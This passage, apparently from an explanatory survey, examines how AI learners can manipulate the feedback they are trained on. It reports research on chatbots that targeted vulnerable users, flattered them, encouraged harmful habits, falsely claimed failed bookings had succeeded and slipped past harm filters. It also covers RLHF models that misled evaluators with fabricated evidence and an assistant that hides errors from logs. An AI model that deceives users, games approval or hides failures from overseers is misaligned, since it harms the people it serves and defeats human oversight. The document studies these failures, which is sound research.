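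Armstrong has also considered whether changing the rewards could expose a manipulator. If the reward for medicine were 100, the child would ask the father, whereas an honest learner's conclusion should not depend on which goal has the highest reward. He imagined an AI that could give people almost any values through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. If it turned them into fanatics for whichever goal was easiest to achieve, a small change in the rewards would produce fanatics for a different goal, and a tester could notice. But the AI might instead make people agree with whatever it suggests. That would be useful under almost any rewards, so the AI would do this in every version of the test.

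Everitt and Hutter describe a more direct test. Before acting, the learner predicts its average belief after each possible plan and rejects any plan for which that average differs from its present belief. If the child starts with even odds on the two careers and can predict both parents' answers, the test forbids it to exploit them, but also to ask either parent at all, since each answer would move its belief in a known direction. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that in some cases no plan may pass. The chess agent would pass the test because its average belief stays at 1/2.

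### Learning from what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and they explain it with an envelope. If an agent must maximize the reward function that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. Under the remedy, the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

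To apply this, a designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines the correct goal in each world by what the learner would have concluded there under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The learner can depart from the default, but its actual behaviour no longer determines its goal. If the default is to ask the mother, the goal is whatever she would say. The child may ask the father instead, but his answer counts only as evidence about hers.

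The researchers compared this "counterfactual" learner with the original one in a small grid. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1. Both learners used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, over 1,000 runs for each set-up. A learner that asks neither parent continues to treat the two goals as equally likely. The table shows how both learners scored when judged by the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as correct.

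| Parents' answers, as the learner expects them | What the original learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
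| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the original learner can already predict that the mother will say "banker", but under its rule it can adopt the banking goal only after hearing her say so. It therefore takes four extra steps to ask her. This is another certain loss, because going straight to the money would have been better under either goal.

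The second case is more worrying for systems that collect feedback, because the learner does not have to influence anyone. Both parents would say "doctor", so the learner cannot gain by choosing between them. It gains instead by not asking, because the money is worth half of 10 to it as long as it stays uncertain. A company that expects an unwelcome answer from its users can benefit in the same way by leaving the question out of its survey.

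In the third case, the original learner asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it scores −0.3 because the researchers chose to treat the mother's answer as correct, and this lowers its average to 2.45. If they had chosen the father's answer instead, the original learner would have done as well as the counterfactual one. The experiment shows that the counterfactual learner reliably pursues the goal its designer defined, but it doesn't test whether that goal is the right one.

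### What the remedy needs

Someone has to choose the default policy, and that choice determines whose judgment counts and under what conditions. If the default includes a leading question, the learner will pursue whatever answer that question produces. The remedy also protects only against the learner's own influence. If a political campaign has persuaded a voter, the answer she would have given had the chatbot stayed silent still reflects the campaign's influence.

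The learner must then work out what would have happened under the default. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which supersedes Everitt and Hutter's report, states that this requires people's feedback to come from stable causal mechanisms that the learner can study and that work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. A grid with two parents meets this condition. With a chatbot, nobody observes what a particular user would have said without the conversation. A developer can withhold the chatbot from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, but this gives only a group average. The longer people have lived with a system, the harder it is to say what they would have wanted without it.

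Another difficulty, which Everitt and Hutter point out, is that a counterfactual learner cannot ask for the information it needs, because it learns only from the feedback it would have received under the default policy. If that policy never leads to a question about some new situation, the learner has to extrapolate from what people would have said about other situations. It must also simulate both the hypothetical feedback and the real future, possibly at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

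People may also want to correct the learner in ways that nobody planned, but a counterfactual learner may ignore corrections they would not have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that much of the work therefore has to be finished rigorously in advance. Even "asking a parent" needs a definition that a machine cannot satisfy by asking something that only resembles a parent.

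*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a partial solution, in which the learner plans as if its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to cause or prevent a change, and people can replace the process if it starts to give bad results. An uninfluenceable process rules out steering the user's answers, but the learner still has an incentive to gather information faster, which could lead it to interrogate her forcefully about her preferences.

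### Christiano's objection

Four years before the paper on pitfalls, Armstrong and Christiano debated whether a well-designed learner would have any motive to manipulate. They were discussing inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. In the cooperative version (CIRL), only the person knows the reward function, and the AI tries to maximize it while learning from what she does.

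Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that these methods lack an adequate model of people and are therefore open to manipulation by the AI itself. An AI that assumes people are perfectly rational, and can predict and influence them, could force someone to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximize. A richer set of models would not help, because the AI could steer the choice among them in the same way.

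Christiano replied in the comments that a Bayesian learner would not do this. The usual model assumes that a person's values are set before the AI first acts and that her statements are effects of those values. The AI's belief about her values is then a martingale whatever it does, so it cannot expect to shift that belief toward an easy goal.

Christiano thought the argument held even when the model was badly wrong. Suppose the AI assumes that people always report their values correctly, and that it could easily make someone say she likes death. If it treats her statement as evidence of her values, it must not recognize that its own action produced the statement, so it has no reason to use that influence. He wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong described. He saw only two ways to get the behaviour. A designer could specify directly how the AI should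 update on what people say, without modelling why they say it, or could use a model in which values depend on the AI's actions.

A commenter called jessicata illustrated the argument with numbers. An AI assigns a 40% probability to a man liking heroin. Taking it is worth 5 to him if he likes it and −5 if he does not, and not taking it is worth 0. The AI assumes that he will report his preference correctly 80% of the time whether or not it gives him heroin. Giving it to him has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI would learn just as much without giving it to him, so it does not. He would probably ask for more after a dose, but the AI's model does not predict this.

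She then described a different AI, which she thought Armstrong might have in mind. It has one model, P, for predicting what people will say, and another, Q, for inferring their values from what they say. It scores an action a by

score(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σ_U Q(U | s, a) U(a)

where s is the man's statement and U is a possible utility function. (Her version also allows for uncertainty about the resulting state of the world.) Suppose P correctly predicts that he will say he likes heroin after a dose, while Q still treats the statement as 80% reliable. On hearing it, the AI's belief that he likes heroin rises to

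0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

By this calculation, giving him heroin is worth about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or 2.3, so the AI gives it to him. The AI has a motive to manipulate him only because P reflects the fact that the dose will produce the statement and Q does not.

jessicata and Christiano regarded this as a strange design that nobody had proposed for learning human values. Armstrong said it was not what he meant. In his version, the AI assumes that people are always rational and interprets everything they do to fit that assumption. If a man takes more heroin after the AI forces it on him, the AI concludes that he likes heroin when someone has forced it on him. If a woman says she is perfectly happy while the AI threatens her with a gun, the AI concludes that she likes such threats. The AI attributes to people a more complicated set of values that fits their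 manipulated behaviour, rather than using the manipulation to change its view of their values.

### Whether anyone can build the model

Christiano and Armstrong disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano conceded that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, and doubted that it was possible. Armstrong agreed that values fixed before the AI acts would solve the problem of bias, but said that most value learning proposals did not meet that condition and that he had not seen a decent Bayesian one. In the discussion of a later post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, he said CIRL was free of bias in principle but not in practice.

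Christiano's argument applies to a learner that uses a single model to interpret people and to plan its actions. RLHF instead uses a reward model to interpret people's judgments and a separate policy to pursue high scores, so the design that looked strange in 2016 is close to common practice. Everitt and Hutter explain that engineers find separate components convenient and that full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, but that the separation lets an agent outsmart the component that interprets its feedback.

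A system trained by trial and error can also influence people without understanding that it does. If a reply leads users to give higher ratings, training will reinforce it whether or not the system represents the reason. Christiano's claim that an AI will not use an influence it fails to recognize holds for an AI that plans with an explicit model, but trained systems that steer their users show that the claim can fail for an AI without one.

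Another view in the discussion of *Uninfluenceable agents* was that people construct many of their values by reflecting over time, so these values may not exist before the AI acts. A person may know whether she is having a pleasant afternoon but have no settled view on how the universe should look in the distant future. If so, a model that assumes all her values exist before the AI first acts is false, even though it removes the AI's motive to steer her. One reply was that such values already exist implicitly in how her brain works, since otherwise she would have no reason to care where her reflection led.

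### Misled without a motive

Everitt and Hutter give an example that separates the motive to manipulate from the error that manipulation exploits. Paper clips are easier for a robot to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a suggestive question that will almost certainly get the answer "paper clips". A more intelligent learner would recognize that the question allowed only one plausible answer and would learn nothing from that answer.

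Now suppose that the robot has no preference between the products and uses the suggestive wording only because it is shorter. It assumes that the supervisor names the product she prefers 80% of the time, whatever the wording, and it treats her answers as independent. In fact, this wording gets "paper clips" 90% of the time, whatever she prefers. If the robot begins with even odds and gets nine answers of "paper clips" and one of "pencils", it will put the odds at 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of paper clips. With the correct likelihood, the odds would still be even.

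The robot calculates that the process is unriggable, because it expects the same average belief from any wording. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable depend on ξ, the learner's prior, so they describe what the learner expects to happen. If the prior is wrong, a process that satisfies them can still push the conclusion in one direction every time.

More data from the same supervisor would only make the robot more confident. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the learner never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot use the data to check its likelihood (the assumed probability of each answer given a reward function), and the designer has to supply one. Designers often use the exponential rule behind the Bradley-Terry formula, but tampered answers need not follow it.

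A learner cannot determine a person's preferences from behaviour alone. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), observed that a person who always acts perfectly on one set of preferences looks exactly like a person who always does the worst possible thing by the opposite preferences. Rohin Shah agreed that no learner can tell them apart without further assumptions. In the discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one participant who likes CIRL wrote that it depends on a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to observations, and added, "We do not have this."

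Removing the motive still helps, because a learner that gains nothing from a leading question will ask one only by accident, while a riggable learner has a reason to search for the most effective one. But a wrong likelihood can also prevent people from correcting the learner's mistakes. If the supervisor notices that the robot is making the wrong thing and tells it that she wants pencils, it will keep making paper clips if it judges her correction uninformative.

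## Chatbots trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training a chatbot on users' approval can lead the chatbot itself to manipulate, even when nobody intended it to.

### An experiment with simulated users

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training kept it from giving harmful replies in most of their scenarios. Repeatedly releasing a model to real people and retraining it on their ratings would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models played the users. These simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to give more replies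 like the former and fewer like the latter. They repeated the process, using the updated model for each new round of conversations, until the ratings stopped rising.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of feedback companies get from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Standard RLHF instead needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt.

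| Scenario | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Good news about a booking, and no mention of errors | To claim success after the booking tool failed, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
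| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

This behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method has no special way to search for new tactics and can only reinforce what the model happens to say. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

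Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and users who took the risky action enjoyed it. The experiment shows what behaviour training can produce when feedback rewards it, but not how often real users give such feedback. They call the result "feedback gaming" because the model exploits how users rate its replies, without necessarily changing what users want in any lasting way.

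### Singling out the users it could manipulate

Many people who confide in a chatbot would rather it told them a difficult truth than endorsed their addiction. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful behaviour, and the others to appropriate advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

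Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the other 98% appropriately. It had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest ratings, because it would have lost the majority's approval by encouraging everyone and the gameable users' approval by giving everyone good advice.

The model also learned to target gameable users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. In another test, the two kinds of user had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could distinguish them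 only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) warned that any information a model retains about individual users lets it exploit their particular weaknesses. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them, but training can still lead it to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

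### Why filters and safety tests did not reliably catch it

The most promising remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the highly rated ones before training. This reduced harm in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to discourage users from booking. It told one user who wanted tickets to a film festival that reading subtitles through several films could be tiring.

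The filter missed much of this, even though the researchers' instructions said that users could not see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive to manipulate in place.

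The researchers also mixed in standard safety training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

Even without the extra data, the tests often showed little change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger targeted behaviour. A language model can check conversations with the kinds of users seen in training and detect open encouragement of harm, but it often misses subtle steering. Usually only the developer has those conversations.

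When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked for openly malicious reasoning would have found very little. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it cannot be used to determine whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

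About six months after the experiment, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

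OpenAI believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone.

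Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough of these problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none that counted toward the release decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between replies, and patterns of use, so they would tend to count successful flattery as an improvement, just as the new reward signal did. OpenAI released the update because of these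 positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

After the incident, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with replies that people soon regret, but it would not have helped Alice, who was truly satisfied with an assistant that supported her unhealthy eating.

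As in the experiment, training on approval made a model more agreeable in harmful ways, and the usual tests did not detect it. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's manner, not the targeting of a vulnerable few. A change that affects everyone is easier to notice, and OpenAI noticed this one within days. If the updated model had misled only 2% of users and treated the rest well, there would have been fewer complaints and the averages would have looked even better.

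### Flattering everyone or only some

Whether training produces general flattery or targeting may depend on what the model can tell about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions determined the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half, and usually hid each user's wish from the model.

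They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. This figure barely changed when training included no validation-seeking users, and it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share of users.

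The model could still tell at-fault posters from others about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking it for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. In the runs where a quarter or half of the training users wanted validation, the model's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points on average, and by 11 points when the poster asked to be told if they were wrong.

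When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted the users who wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of these posters, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than before training. An arbitrary tag for each type of user did not lead to targeting in the one run that used one. Favourite colours did in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear how obvious a clue has to be.

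These results may explain GPT-4o's general flattery, because real users seldom say that they want validation, but OpenAI's account gives too little detail to check this. The results also show how approval can mislead a value learner about people who never gave misleading feedback. A learner that cannot tell users apart fits one average to all of them, so feedback from users who want validation also changes how it treats users who explicitly want the truth.

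### How real users rated disempowering conversations

Both experiments used simulated users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they defined as leading users to false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and Anthropic published a summary of the results.

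Severe cases were rare. The potential to distort the user's beliefs was severe in about 1 conversation in 1,300, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These figures measure the potential for harm, since the researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude most often confirmed a user's speculation, which the user then built on. Where actions were at risk, Claude often wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user seemed to send unchanged.

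The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the disempowerment concerned users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

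This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. People who rate conversations may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic also stresses that these users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and usually accepted its answer. Many of these conversations may not count as manipulation under the definition used so far. Even so, a thumbs-up from a user who was told what to value is poor evidence of what they valued beforehand.

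Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, the reward model used to train an assistant, would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set of replies. A reward based on more than users' ratings can therefore avoid making the problem worse, though this one did not correct it.

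Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose. Training on approval could have caused this rise, but so could changes in who uses Claude, what they discuss and which conversations they rate. The researchers could not separate these causes.

### Rewarding a change of belief

Training on approval rewards a chatbot for influencing users only when the influence pleases them. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded influence directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A small language model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger model played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns and a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for using the correct format. The researchers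 never told it to mislead.

A stubborn juror began at a probability of 0.1, so the largest possible rise was 0.9. After 100 training steps, the average rise had gone from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Both models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles that were not in their training.

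Across 8,800 games, the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in the juror's belief included misrepresenting the evidence, inventing evidence and pressing her to change her belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor it over other tactics. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because the models became worse during training at recognizing fabricated claims as false.

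How far this applies to human listeners is uncertain. In the British persuasion trial, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Earlier experiments found that simulated listeners can overreact to tactics that have little effect on people, so a model trained against a simulated juror may learn the juror's peculiarities.

In the remedy that worked best, the researchers gave the prosecutor a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, trained it on clean examples from a stronger model, and then subtracted 0.3 from its reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic it used. This reduced the number of such tactics per game by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. The average belief shift still grew by 31% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief shift was the only goal.

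Without the penalty, the list and the clean examples helped less and less as training continued. Models trained to detect fabrications became almost perfect at it, but used unacceptable tactics about as often as before. Even with the penalty, distortion was harder to reduce than coercion. The same language model imposed the penalties and later counted the tactics, so the prosecutor may partly have learned tactics that this model overlooks, just as the booking assistant learned to get past its filter.

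### Approval as both evidence and target

When a chatbot learns from its own users' approval, users judge replies that also influence their judgment. As with any directed push, a reward model fitted to the ratings learns v + b, where v is now how well the reply serves the user's values and b is how much the reply raises her rating by influencing her judgment.

Training on the best-rated conversations then favours both parts. If v and b are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the top sixteenth of conversations will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on each. Training on these conversations makes the model both more helpful and more manipulative, so evidence of greater helpfulness does not rule out manipulation.

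*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving far from the starting model. For two possible replies, one flattering (F) and one honest (H), the solution is

new odds of F = old odds of F × exp(c × [r(F) − r(H)])

where r is the learned score and c is how strongly training pursues it. Suppose the honest reply serves users better by 1 point, but flattery pushes their ratings up by 1.7. The learned scores then favour flattery by 0.7, and with c equal to 1, its odds double. A model that flattered in 10% of its replies will do so in about 18%.

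If the developer keeps the original model as the starting point and repeats training with the same scores, the share of flattering replies stays at 18%. If each new version becomes the starting point for the next, the odds of flattery double every round, and after five rounds the model flatters in about 78% of its replies. The users' values have not changed, and honesty would still serve the users better.

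The evidence can also get worse with each round. As honest replies become rarer, users have fewer opportunities to reward them. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this in training, where the model so rarely challenged a user that there were few chances to reward it for doing so. The process is also riggable, because the learner's behaviour affects which values it can expect to infer.

Some companies retrain chatbots on their users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased how widely and how deeply people engaged with the characters, and one raised the measure of depth by 19.4%. A better conversation partner would also hold people's attention, so these figures do not show manipulation. Meta's main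 reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta considered users' own signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, and used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples.

To estimate b, a developer needs judgments that the reply did not influence. An outside reviewer can provide them, but may miss subtle steering, as the filter in the booking scenario did. The developer can also ask the same user again later. Asking again might have caught many of the messages that Claude's users regretted sending, but it would probably have missed the false beliefs, because the users who had adopted them were still pleased with the conversation.

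## Evaluators who are led to believe something false

An evaluator may approve of a reply because it gave her a false belief about the facts, whereas users who reward a chatbot for endorsing their gambling usually know what it told them. The evaluator's values don't change, and she still wants a correct answer when she approves a wrong one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of whether ordinary RLHF misleads human evaluators in this way. The manipulator is the learning system itself, although nobody trained it to mislead.

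### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In question answering, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests for that problem (34 on average).

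People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

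Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. The task-specific one was trained on judgments that people had made about similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

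| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators in the second row ended up doing worse than guessing, which would be wrong half the time in the question-answering task.

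Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the programs produced after RLHF. A few gullible people do not explain the averages either, since error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every set-up. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flaws in the original reward seem to be responsible.

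These verdicts also became weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators accept 80% of correct answers both before and after training with the task-specific reward. An approval is then about twice as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one before training (0.80 / 0.41), but only about 1.2 times as likely afterwards (0.80 / 0.65). A learner that keeps using the old ratio will be too confident in every new approval.

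### How the outputs misled people

The models invented evidence before RLHF too, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, it was more convincing. One evaluator who agreed with a wrong answer about the economics of scientific publishing cited its made-up statistics as a reason. The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, one argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

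In programming tasks, incorrect programs that the model wrote after RLHF often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from before RLHF usually failed the first test. In one case, the program from after RLHF passed the evaluator's checks and the earlier program did not, even though the later program passed fewer of the official tests (26.8%, compared with 58.3%). Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

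Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to identify, with almost perfect accuracy, bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

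The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and evaluators of similar ability within each task. Evaluators with more expertise or more time might have caught more errors, but many real ratings come from untrained users who spend about a minute on each comparison.

### A shopping assistant that stops reporting what it knows

A model that misleads evaluators might itself have become confused about the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The assistant had evidence that the cheapest product had the feature, evidence that it didn't, or no evidence either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

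| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating after training, a 48% increase. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the facts and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. The paper's "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability that the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. A score of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and 1 means that they are unrelated. RLHF raised the score by about 0.29. It damaged the link between the model's beliefs and its claims much more than the beliefs themselves.

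Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, also became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping scenarios after RLHF. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. A fact-checker that examined each sentence separately would miss this. Paltering became more harmful too. Before RLHF, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 in how well the evaluator's eventual purchase served the user. After RLHF, the associated loss was 0.89.

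### Putting the evaluator's belief into the formula

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of such cases. An AI system does something, s, such as running a series of commands. The evaluator sees only an observation, o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each possible s after seeing o. If G(s) is how much she values what actually happened, then her expected value for the observation is

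g(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

and she chooses between two observations with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[g(o) − g(o′)]).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with her expectation in place of the true value. She applies her real values to what she thinks happened.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If a given behaviour s always produces the same observation o, RLHF will therefore learn that the value of s is g(o), the value the evaluator infers from o. Lang and colleagues call this learned value G_obs(s). Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator, whatever its true value.

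The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error for s is G_obs(s) − G(s) when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G(s) − G_obs(s) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and also looks better to the evaluator.
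- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but is truly worse.

Overjustification can be completely honest. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends her weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Her adviser is better informed about the work, but the meeting is less useful.

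They prove that, when each behaviour always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by RLHF's standard but not truly best must show at least one of the two failures. (The proof compares it with a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose.)

### Hiding an error, or making one to prove a point

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so we can suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6.

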